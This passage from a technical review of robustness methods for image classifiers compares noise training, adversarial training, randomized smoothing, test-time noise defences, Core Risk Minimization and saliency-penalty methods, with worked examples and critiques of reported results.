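Zhang and colleagues also find that noise-type methods generalise better, meaning that their robustness falls less from training images to test images. Under noise of up to 0.03, the ResNet-18 score drops by 4.8 points after uniform noise training, 3.9 after tail-average training and 11.4 after PGD training. Under the 20-step attack, the drop is 25.0 points for PGD training and 0.04 for uniform noise training. The uniform noise drop is this small because that network already fails on its training images.

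The theory behind this result concerns how smoothly the training objective changes with the network's parameters. In attack training, a tiny change in the parameters can make a different perturbation the worst one, so the gradient can jump. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the generalisation gap therefore includes a term that grows with the perturbation budget and, for a fixed number of training steps, does not vanish as training images are added. Random draws don't depend on the parameters, and the corresponding bound for noise and the tail average has no such term.

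An upper bound can't show that the real gap is large. One form of attack training also doesn't fit the pattern. Adversarial logit pairing, which also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, has a gap of 5.9 points under noise of up to 0.08, compared with 6.2 for uniform noise training. However, the pairing method's accuracy on clean images is only 74.0 per cent.

### Two measurements of the tail average

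Robey and colleagues reported in 2022 that the tail average balances accuracy and robustness better than attack training does, with much less computation. In the benchmark, it was less accurate than PGD training and took twice as long to run. Both experiments use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and similar training settings, so they are easy to compare.

Their main score is the share of images on which at least 99 per cent of random perturbations leave the answer correct. Robey and colleagues calculate it over all test images, whereas Zhang and colleagues again use only the images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' benchmark figures by clean accuracy puts the two sets of scores on nearly the same scale.

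| Training method | Clean, Robey and colleagues | Robust to 99% of noise, Robey and colleagues | Clean, benchmark | Robust to 99% of noise, benchmark (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38 | 79.17 | 94.85 | 85.2 |
| Uniform noise | 94.21 | 79.19 | 94.17 | 89.4 |
| Tail average | 93.82 | 88.55 | 89.91 | 83.2 |
| PGD training | 84.38 | 82.32 | 83.83 | 82.2 |

The two experiments agree almost exactly on PGD training but disagree on ordinary noise training. Robey and colleagues found that ordinary noise training did not improve this score, which left the tail average with a clear lead. In the benchmark, it reaches 89.4, higher than the tail average in either experiment. Robey and colleagues also write that the tail average leads all other methods by more than six points, but their table shows a lead of 5.65 over the best of them, a form of attack training called DALE.

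The choice of ρ, the fraction of draws in the tail, may explain part of the difference. Robey and colleagues selected it from eight values between 0.01 and 4, and noted with some surprise that larger values tended to give more robustness to noise. When ρ is at least 1, their algorithm no longer selects a tail. It lowers the threshold until all 20 draws count, so the update follows the gradient of the mean loss. The method is then equivalent to noise training with K = 20, up to a scale factor.

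They also found that lowering ρ raises accuracy under attack but reduces clean accuracy. A smaller ρ in the benchmark would therefore explain why its tail-average network is less accurate on clean images and more resistant to PGD.

Robey and colleagues report a balance between clean accuracy and robustness to random noise, but their method offers little protection against attacks. Under attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.71 per cent, compared with 47.07 per cent for PGD training. The figures are 3.11 and 44.89 per cent on photographs of house numbers, and 26.03 and 94.45 per cent on handwritten digits.

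The benchmark's timings also contradict the claim that the tail average takes less compute than PGD. Training with twenty draws takes about twenty times as long as ERM, while a ten-step PGD search and the final update together take about ten times as long. Robey and colleagues tried between 1 and 20 rounds of fresh draws to set the threshold, and each extra round adds 20 forward passes. The tail average would take less compute than PGD only with fewer draws, which they found gave less robustness.

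### Voting over noisy copies

Noise can provide a guarantee against attack if the classifier also uses it when making predictions. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) train a network on images with Gaussian noise. At test time, they add fresh noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common answer. The resulting classifier is called the smoothed classifier.

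Let p be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. With two classes, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. Length is again the root of the summed squares, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.32. With more classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ for the most common answer and Φ⁻¹ for the runner-up.

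The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the attacked image. An attack of length r moves the centre of the cloud by r/σ standard deviations. Among all networks that are right with probability p on the original cloud, the one most vulnerable to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Its probability of being right falls to

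$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big),$$

and any other network does at least as well. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, an attack of length 0.2 can reduce the probability from 0.9 to 0.69 at worst, and the vote still goes the right way. At 0.32 the worst case reaches one half, where the guarantee ends.

The argument does not depend on how the network was trained, but noise training matters because an ordinary network often misclassifies noisy images, which makes p small. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so an Avg-Ex model in normal use, which answers once without noise, has no certificate.

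Voting requires many forward passes because the program has to estimate p from a sample. If all n copies receive the same answer, the 99.9 per cent lower confidence bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.38, and 100,000 certify 0.95. The program needs these passes for every prediction it certifies, but not during training.

The certified region is also small compared with the attacks in the benchmark. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image may change, a radius of 0.32 covers changes of up to about 1.5/255 in each. Covering changes of 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.25 would require p to be within about 10⁻¹² of 1. A larger σ extends the radius for the same p, but it also lowers p by obscuring the object.

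A mask would ease this conflict. The same proof applies when both the noise and the perturbation stay inside a marked region, and a network that ignores that region keeps a high p however strong the noise is. Changing 400 masked pixels by 0.3 each gives a perturbation of length 6. With σ = 2, certifying that length requires p = 0.9987, or about 5,100 unanimous votes. However, the classifier would need a mask for every test image, whereas Avg-Ex needs them only during training.

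### Defences that keep the noise on at test time

Several studies from 2026 add noise during prediction without taking a vote. Their models are hard to evaluate because an attacker computes the gradient with one noise draw, but the network predicts with another. The attack may then fail even though there is a perturbation that works for most draws. An attack called *expectation over transformation* (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws.

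In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) apply Gaussian noise and then repeated bilateral filtering, both in training and at test time. A bilateral filter smooths an image but keeps its edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. They tested the components on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Ordinary gradient attack | Attack that averages over noise |
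|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

Accounting for the randomness removes about half of the apparent benefit of noise. The remaining benefit is still larger than the benchmark finds for noise in training alone, and the two components together help more than the sum of their separate gains. Stalder and colleagues explain this by the shape of the region of successful attacks around an image. Noise moves an attacked image out of a thin region but not a broad one, while a filter works best on perturbations far from the original image.

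The same preprocessing also helps networks trained on attacks. A larger network trained on attacks and a million synthetic images had 58.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. With the preprocessing, its accuracy rose by about nine points to 67.24 per cent under standard AutoAttack, but by only about four points to 62.36 per cent under the version that averages over noise.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) report much higher figures in *DIGN*. They freeze a network already trained on attacks, insert small trainable adapters before its activation functions, and train the adapters on attacks under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. At test time, the system adds fresh noise, applies 50 passes of a bilateral filter and makes one prediction. The attacks used in training and testing both average over noise.

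| Version, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack-trained network | 82.19 | 46.99 |
| Adapters and noise | 82.97 | 69.99 |
| Adapters, noise and test-time filter | 82.31 | 76.11 |
| Adapters trained with noise, no noise or filter at test time | 81.90 | 37.38 |

In the last row, with the noise turned off, the adapted network is less robust than the original network, so the protection depends on randomness at test time. Noise alone is not enough, since adding it to the original network without adapters reduces accuracy under AutoAttack to 39.04 per cent.

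Ye and colleagues attribute the effect to the gradients. For the same image under two noise draws, the directions that increase the loss are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.00095. For a network with noise but no adapters, the average is 0.43. An attacker needs a single perturbation that works for most draws, but the gradients from different draws have almost no direction in common.

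This also makes the attack hard to carry out well. If all the gradients have the same length, then at a cosine of 0.00095 an average of 30 gradients has a squared error about 35 times the squared length of the true mean gradient. An attacker would need around a thousand draws per step to bring the squared error down to that squared length. At a cosine of 0.43, the squared error with 30 draws would be only 0.04 times the squared length.

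The measured accuracies are consistent with this. Without the filter, accuracy under a 20-step attack falls from 74.90 per cent with 5 noise draws per step to 70.33 with 20 and 68.67 with 30, and it has not levelled off. With the filter, it falls only from 80.49 with 5 draws to 79.67 with 30. Two other attacks don't average gradients over the noise. One computes gradients with the noise off, and the other searches using only the network's scores. Both leave accuracy near 76 per cent, which makes the result more credible, but an attack with many more draws would be a stronger test.

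*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a hidden layer, with components that vary together rather than independently. The method compares the layer's activations for clean and modified images to measure which activations change and which change together. It then adds Gaussian noise with the same pattern of variation to the layer while retraining the later layers on clean images. The noise appears to stay on at test time, and the paper does not describe attacks that average over it.

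The next table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing. Both kinds of noise have the same average variance per unit.

| Change to the test image | No noise | Independent noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gradient attack | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Motion blur | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Rotation | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Black square over part of the image | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

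The attack result should be treated with caution because of the missing average, and PGD training did better in any case. Under a weaker attack, it reached 0.74 accuracy, compared with 0.57 for structured noise. Blur, rotation and the black square involve no attacker, so the missing average does not affect those results. The square spans about 17 of the image's 28 pixels in each direction. Noise shaped by such squares protects against it, but independent noise does not. Preble and colleagues also found that noise shaped by one natural change seldom helps against another, so whoever trains the network has to know what kind of change to expect.

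## Noise outside the object: the ImageNet experiment

Experiments with noise on the whole image can't show whether a network learns to ignore a marked region. Singla and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, with about a million training photographs and the core masks that people had approved neuron by neuron. Their method, Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), trains a network to give the right label when noise covers everything except the object:

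$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\ \ell\big(f(x+z\odot(1-c);\theta),y\big)\Big].$$

The outer expectation averages over the training images x, with their core masks c and labels y. The inner expectation averages over Gaussian noise z. For an image whose core region is unknown, c is 1 everywhere, so the noise disappears and leaves the ordinary loss ℓ(f(x; θ), y). CoRM is therefore the same as ERM when no image has a mask, and a dataset can combine images with and without masks.

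Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core region, not just to the labelled shortcuts, because they had far more masks for core regions than for shortcuts.

### The training recipe

In practice, CoRM replaces the inner expectation with a single noise draw per image. The network trains on the noisy image instead of the clean one, so each training step needs one forward and one backward pass, as in ERM. But networks trained this way overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on clean images. Singla and colleagues therefore leave the noise out of randomly chosen batches, for example half of them.

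Doing so restores the clean loss that Avg-Ex includes from the start. If a fraction q of the batches has noise, the expected loss for an image is

$$(1-q)\,\ell(x)+q\,\mathbb E_z\big[\ell(x+z\odot(1-c))\big].$$

This is 1 − q times the Avg-Ex objective with α = q/(1 − q). With noise in half the batches, CoRM minimises the same objective as Avg-Ex with α = 1, but each step takes half as many passes as Avg-Ex does with one draw.

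The training mask for an image combines the activation maps of all the core neurons of its class, even those that respond weakly to that image. This makes the masks less accurate but allows training on many more images. Rescaling gives every map a peak of 1, so a neuron that barely responds can still keep noise off some region, possibly the wrong one.

The masks are also soft, so some noise falls on the object. Widening the masks would reduce this noise, but it would also keep noise off the object's surroundings, and the network could then use shortcuts there without penalty. Singla and colleagues widen the masks only for testing.

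They also tried a gradient penalty, alone and combined with noise. Their version penalizes the squared length of (1 − c) ⊙ ∇ₓℓ, where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss.

All the networks were ResNet-50s, trained for 15 epochs without data augmentation. Random cropping, a standard way to vary training images, could not be used directly because the masks fitted only the central crop of each photograph. Singla and colleagues suggest cropping the image and its mask together, or computing a new mask after each crop. They wanted to show that the approach was feasible, not to reach the highest accuracy.

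### Core accuracy, spurious accuracy and RCS

*Core accuracy* is a network's accuracy when noise covers everything outside the widened core mask. *Spurious accuracy* is its accuracy when noise covers the core instead. Both use noise with σ = 0.25 and average the results over classes. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

Singla and Feizi originally defined both measures by adding noise to the labelled core or spurious features. They measured each accuracy only on images that had the required mask, which on the larger dataset would have meant comparing 357 classes with 985. The revised version uses the same images for both measures, and the two noise masks are exact complements. The choice of σ still matters. In the original experiments, core accuracy stayed high for some classes as the noise grew but fell rapidly for most.

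The difference between the two accuracies is a poor way to compare networks. A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls, so the difference is small even if the network relies mainly on the object. *Relative core sensitivity* (RCS) corrects for this by dividing the difference by the largest value it could have.

Let a_C be the core accuracy, a_S the spurious accuracy and ā their mean. For a given ā, the two can move apart only until a_C reaches 1, where the difference is 2(1 − ā), or a_S reaches 0, where it is 2ā. The smaller of these is the limit, so

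$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. For example, the ResNet-50s trained with ERM had a core accuracy of 52.02 per cent and a spurious accuracy of 12.12 per cent. The mean is 32.07, so the largest possible difference is 64.14 points. The actual difference is 39.90 points, which gives an RCS of 0.62.

The formula comes from Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They called the score relative foreground sensitivity and computed it from outlines of the whole object in ten broad classes of ImageNet photographs.

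### What the noise improved

Singla and colleagues trained four networks with each method. The table gives the mean and spread of their results, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.37 ± 0.67 | 52.02 ± 1.95 | 12.12 ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Noise | 73.74 ± 0.69 | 59.23 ± 6.36 | 11.49 ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
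| Gradient penalty | 75.06 ± 0.11 | 54.37 ± 1.66 | 12.37 ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 74.95 ± 0.19 | 63.86 ± 2.92 | 8.97 ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

Noise alone raised core accuracy by 7.21 points, but the results varied widely between runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of this gain is about 3.3 points, which is too large to rule out chance with only four runs per method. The evidence is stronger for noise and the penalty together, which raised core accuracy by 11.84 points with a standard error of about 1.8. It is unclear how much the penalty adds to noise, because the 4.63-point difference between the combination and noise alone has a standard error of 3.5. Clean accuracy hardly changed under any of the methods.

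The test uses the same kind of noise as the training, and its masks come from the same neurons. Higher core accuracy may therefore mean only that the network has learned to tolerate noise around the object, and it could still rely on the background in an ordinary photograph. The gradient penalty, which adds no noise to the training images, improved core accuracy by only 2.35 points. But if the network had learned to tolerate noise everywhere, its spurious accuracy should also have been higher. Spurious accuracy hardly changed with noise alone and was lowest for the combination, which is evidence against general tolerance but not against tolerance limited to the object's surroundings.

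Replacing the background with another real one would be a better test, and it can also be used in training instead of noise. *ForAug* (2025) describes a system that cuts objects out of ImageNet photographs with an automatic segmenter, fills the holes, and pastes the objects onto a variety of other backgrounds during training. Cropping doesn't cause a problem either, because it happens after the object is in place.

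### Forty-two pretrained models

Singla and colleagues also used the noise test to compare 42 existing models. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which divide an image into square tiles and relate every tile to the others. They concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features. Two transformer versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, had the lowest scores, 0.12 and 0.14. CLIP classified the photographs by matching them to short descriptions of each class, without training on ImageNet labels.

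Four of the 42 models show how the score behaves. DeiT-B and ViT-T/16 are transformers trained on labelled images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Difference | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.22 | 84.47 | 57.59 | 26.88 | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B | 95.76 | 94.62 | 91.61 | 3.01 | 0.22 |
| ViT-T/16 | 61.06 | 36.81 | 11.73 | 25.08 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.62 | 69.32 | 58.92 | 10.40 | 0.14 |

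The raw difference for ResNet-50 is nine times that for DeiT-B, but its RCS is only about twice as high. ViT-T/16 loses 24 points when noise covers everything outside the core, more than any other model in the audit. It still has the fourth-highest RCS because noise on the object harms it even more.

RCS does not fully correct for differences in noise tolerance. When ā is above one half, the formula is equivalent to

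$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{e_S-e_C}{e_S+e_C},$$

where e_C and e_S are the error rates with noise outside and inside the core. Both include the mistakes that the model makes without noise. These cancel in the numerator but count twice in the denominator, so they lower the score, especially when noise adds few new mistakes. For CLIP ViT-B/16, they make up about two thirds of the denominator.

Replacing the two error rates with the two drops in accuracy that the noise causes removes mistakes on clean images from the score. ResNet-50 then scores 0.63 and DeiT-B 0.57, much closer together than before. But among models with ordinary supervised training, 12 of the 13 convolutional networks still score above 12 of the 14 transformers, so mistakes on clean images account for only part of the difference between the two groups.

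Noise on individual shortcuts, however, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 more than that of a ViT-B/32 transformer for all 23 background features that Singla and colleagues illustrate. For one feature in photographs of loggerhead turtles, accuracy fell by 73.8 points for the ResNet and 30.8 points for the transformer. These drops are not adjusted for how well each model tolerates noise in general, which may explain some of the transformer's advantage.

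The comparison also depends on noise strength. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested seven levels, from σ = 0.12 to σ = 0.82. At low levels, transformers sometimes relied less on the foreground than ResNets. The transformers' scores rose with the noise, while the ResNets' scores stayed mostly stable. The audit of the 42 models used only σ = 0.25, near the bottom of that range.

Most of the models probably saw the test images during training. The training and test sets of Salient ImageNet-1M together contain 1,281,167 photographs, the same number as ImageNet's own training set. This overlap gives models trained on ImageNet labels an advantage over CLIP, whose mistakes on images without noise already lower its RCS. It does not affect the ResNet-50s in the CoRM experiment, which Singla and colleagues trained without the test images.

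The audit's other main result is that ResNets trained against attacks on the whole image had a lower average RCS than ordinary ResNets, 0.38 compared with 0.44. The training used two attack budgets, which limit the total length of the perturbation, and the whole decrease comes from the larger one. With a budget of 3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both scored 0.31. With a budget of 1, they scored 0.42 and 0.48, close to the 0.42 and 0.46 of the ordinary versions.

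### Later audits without noise

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, who include all three CoRM authors, abandoned the noise test in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022). They objected that noise makes images unnatural and that the results were too sensitive to the size of the noise. They also considered drops under noise unsuitable for comparing different models, since some models, especially transformers, have noise in their training data.

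Their new test uses ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set. For each class with a known spurious feature, they rank the images by how strongly the spurious neurons respond. An otter in rippling water, for example, would rank above one on land. They compare accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 per cent.

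CLIP did better on the low-ranked images than its accuracy on the high-ranked ones predicted, which contradicts the earlier conclusion about CLIP. Attack-trained models did worse than predicted, which agrees with the earlier audit. The rankings still depend on the neurons of one attack-trained network, but no model is tested on artificial noise.

Moayeri and colleagues examined attack training more closely in twenty ResNets. RCS fell as the attack budget grew in networks trained with a limit on the perturbation's total length, but not in those trained with a separate limit on each pixel. They repeated the comparison on ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. It was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks with a length limit and five of the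 ten with a per-pixel limit.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), an independent group, also avoided noise in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, partly because it requires accurate outlines of the regions to be covered. For each of 100 classes, they collected 75 photographs that show a shortcut but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Their score is the probability that a model gives a higher class probability to a real example of the class than to one of these photographs, so a perfect score is 1.

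| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, attack-trained | ImageNet | 0.651 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

Attack training again looks harmful, while transformers do about as well as convolutional networks. However, Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the absent class. All four classifiers were convolutional and one was attack-trained, so the selection favours transformers and disadvantages attack-trained networks.

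Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes, including the hummingbird. Adding noise only to labelled spurious features would therefore miss the bird feeder. CoRM would add noise to the feeder unless the core mask happened to cover it.

Other work does not consistently rank one type of network above the other. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found transformers more robust than convolutional networks on three benchmarks when pretrained on a large enough dataset. But *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports the opposite effect on ImageNet-9, where transformers with advanced pretraining, including DINOv2, had larger background gaps than standard networks of both types trained only on ImageNet. The gap also persists in recent models. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026),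 a classifier on top of a new vision-language model scored 91.0 per cent with backgrounds from the same class and 79.8 per cent with random ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that the training data matter much more than the training method. In their audit, the accuracy gap between high-ranked and low-ranked images varied about three times as much across classes as across models, and models tended to have large gaps on the same classes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) nevertheless finds that the training method significantly affects how much ImageNet transformers rely on features outside the object.

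As their own remedy, Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five existing models, without noise or masks. They used the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes with a known spurious feature. The retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor. It reduced the accuracy gap by 10 to 20 points, to below 5 per cent, and lowered overall validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

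## Penalising or matching the model's own saliency

Training with noise or attacks uses a human map to choose which pixels to change. The map can also supervise the network more directly. During training, the program computes the network's saliency, meaning which parts of the image the network relies on, and adds a penalty to the loss when this disagrees with the human map. Some methods only reduce saliency in the regions that people marked as irrelevant, while others train the network to match its saliency to the whole map.

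### The gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measure saliency by the input gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit change in each pixel. Their loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\lambda\sum_i\Big(m_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\log p_k\Big)^2+\beta\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and λ is the weight of the penalty. The last term, weight decay, keeps the parameters small. They chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. Even relevant pixels should have small gradients when an image is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

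Minimising this loss takes two rounds of differentiation. The program first differentiates the output with respect to the pixels to find the slopes, then differentiates the squared slopes with respect to the parameters to find how to reduce them. Suppose the patch feature v enters a skin classifier through w₂·ReLU(w₁v), with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and v = 1. The slope with respect to v is w₁w₂ = 1. The squared slope has derivatives 2w₁w₂² = 1 with respect to w₁ and 2w₁²w₂ = 4 with respect to w₂. A step of size 0.05 against them changes the weights to 1.95 and 0.3, which reduces the slope to 0.585. The program must keep the first differentiation in memory for the second. The extra differentiation makes each step slower than in ERM, but only by a constant factor, however many pixels the mask covers.

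Averaging the loss under small noise produces a similar penalty, but that penalty shrinks as the model becomes more confident, while the saliency penalty grows. With two classes, a score s and a probability p for one class, the slope of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p)∂s/∂xᵢ. The saliency penalty squares this slope, so it contains the factor (1 − 2p)², which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.96 at p = 0.99.

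The gradient penalty can also be much stronger. In the earlier linear example with D perfect decoys and one noisy true feature, a penalty on the squared slopes leaves the decoys with a share of

$$b=\frac{D}{D+\lambda P}.$$

With D = 1,000 and P = 10, λ = 900 reduces the decoys' share to 0.1. Avg-Ex needed noise with σ ≈ 42 for the same result. Having many decoys weakens the penalty, just as it weakens the effect of noise, but a larger λ can compensate without adding heavy noise to the image.

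λ is hard to choose because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so validation accuracy may favour a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the classification loss and the penalty are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their test, but a far larger λ reduced accuracy to chance. They used λ = 1,000 in most experiments.

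One of those experiments used pictures of five by five pixels that two rules classified equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, it learned the other rule, although at intermediate settings it used a mixture of both. Masks for about 1,000 pictures, 5 per cent of the dataset, were enough to make it switch, and 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. With a penalty on everything except the corners, the network needed fewer than 100 pictures to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without masks.

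Ross and colleagues also propose a version that needs no human-drawn map. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train a second network with a penalty on those pixels. Repeating this produces a series of networks that rely on different features, and an expert then picks the one that relies on the most sensible features. On handwritten digits with a grey square that revealed the class, one repetition restored normal accuracy.

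### Flat at the training images, steep between them

A penalty on the slopes at the training images can miss a change in the output between those images, as in the earlier example where the output jumps at v = 0.5. Heo and colleagues raise this objection and illustrate it with points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. A three-layer network trained with the gradient penalty and no weight decay has a decision boundary that is vertical near each training point, as it should be, but curves between the points. Strong weight decay (β = 1) straightens it. Training with IBP-Ex gives nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

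Smoothness matters because it limits how much the output can change between training images, even when its slope is zero at each of them. Suppose the training images have v = 0 or v = 1, and the output has zero slope in v at both values. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the slope can rise at a rate M up to the midpoint and must then fall again, so the output can change by at most M/4 between the two values. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, M must be 0.4 or less. Weight decay can impose a limit like this, but it does not distinguish the patch from the lesion, and a network needs an output that bends sharply with the lesion's appearance to separate two kinds of lesion that look alike.

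Heo and colleagues make the argument in Theorem 1 for a Gaussian process with two inputs, the second of which is irrelevant. They treat a zero slope at every training point as additional data and derive a lower limit on how much the output changes when the irrelevant input moves. The limit is proportional to the size of the move and to how quickly functions from the starting distribution tend to vary, so keeping it small requires starting with functions that vary slowly. Giving the irrelevant input its own, slower rate of variation would solve the problem for a Gaussian process, but they point out that neural networks have no such setting for individual features.

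The proof is less rigorous than the theorem's statement suggests. It assumes the move is much smaller than the distance to any training point. It averages over the possible rates of variation while holding fixed some coefficients that depend on those rates, and it multiplies inequalities by coefficients that may be negative, which would reverse the inequalities. The result also limits only the signed change, so it guarantees nothing about the size of the change when the right-hand side is negative. The theorem is better read as support for the intuition than as a formula for how much smoothing a network needs.

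Heo and colleagues also analyse two-layer ReLU networks whose slopes in the masked features are zero at every training point. When those features move away from a training point, the output changes by an amount of the order of the sum of the squared weights times the distance moved. This must be an upper limit, since the output of a network with zero weights on the masked features would not change at all. Weight decay helps by keeping the weights in this limit small, whereas zero slopes at the training points do not limit the change on their own.

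Measurements on their Decoy-MNIST networks fit this account. The median size of the gradient in the decoy half of the image was 0.0023 after training with the gradient penalty and 6.7 after IBP-Ex. But relative to the gradient in the digit half, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. The penalty made the network insensitive to almost everything, including the digit. The loss allows this because shrinking all the gradients also shrinks the masked ones. On the leaf photographs, the penalised network relied on a small part of the leaf, while IBP-Ex used a wider area. Heo and colleagues therefore add the penalty to the loss of PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex, so that one term reduces sensitivity at the training image and the other reduces it in the surrounding region.

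### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues instead extend the penalty itself to the surroundings of each training image. They call the gradient penalty R3, for "right for the right reasons", and their own method R4, where the extra R stands for "robustly". In the notation used so far, its loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\kappa}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\varepsilon;\theta)\big\|_2 .$$

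PGD-Ex looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, while R4 looks for the one where the output is most sensitive to the masked pixels. Let G be the largest masked gradient anywhere in the allowed region. The output can then change by at most G times the length of the perturbation, because the change is the sum of the slopes along the way. Changing 400 pixels by 0.3 each is a perturbation of length 6, so with G = 0.05 the output changes by at most 0.3. Ghitu and colleagues derive a larger limit from a Taylor expansion by assuming that a limit on the gradient also limits how quickly the gradient changes. That assumption is false for an output with tiny, rapid ripples, but the limit of G times the length holds without it.

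The penalty also uses the length of the gradient instead of its square. In the linear decoy example, this removes the decoys completely once λ reaches 2√D/P, which is 6.3 for D = 1,000 and P = 10. A squared penalty becomes negligible as the decoys' weights approach zero, so it never removes them completely.

This maximum is also infeasible to find exactly, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations:

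- **Rand-R4** draws random perturbations of the masked region, computes the gradient at each and keeps the largest value, where Avg-Ex would average over its draws.
- **Adv-R4** changes the masked pixels step by step in the direction that most alters the gradient, and clips the result to the allowed region.
- **Cert-R4** uses interval bounds to calculate a value that the true maximum cannot exceed.

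Keeping the maximum of a few random draws works better for gradients than for losses. In a linear model, a single gradient contains the weights of all 400 pixels in a patch, while random noise changes the loss only through the pixels' combined effect, and their individual effects mostly cancel. But random draws can miss a steep, narrow slope. Suppose v = 0 in the training image and the output rises from 0 to 1 as v goes from 0.49 to 0.51. With κ = 1 and uniform draws, only one draw in a hundred lands on this slope. About a quarter land beyond it, where the loss in Avg-Ex would be high but the gradient is zero again.

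Adv-R4 has a different problem with ReLU networks. Their scores are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece, and small changes to the pixels give the search no direction to follow. Smooth activation functions avoid this, as does applying the method to the predicted probabilities, which curve even where the score is linear.

Cert-R4 first computes an interval for every unit, as in IBP-Ex, and then runs the backward pass with intervals too. Suppose an output is 2·ReLU(v − 0.5), where v is 0 in the training image and may range from 0 to 1. The input to the ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the unit may be off, with a derivative of 0, or on, with a derivative of 1. The gradient of the output is therefore between 0 and 2. The ordinary gradient penalty is zero here because the unit is off at v = 0, but the upper bound of 2 shows that the output can respond to v. Like all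 interval bounds, it may be far too high in a deep network. Ghitu and colleagues report results with ResNet-18 for the other two solvers but not for Cert-R4.

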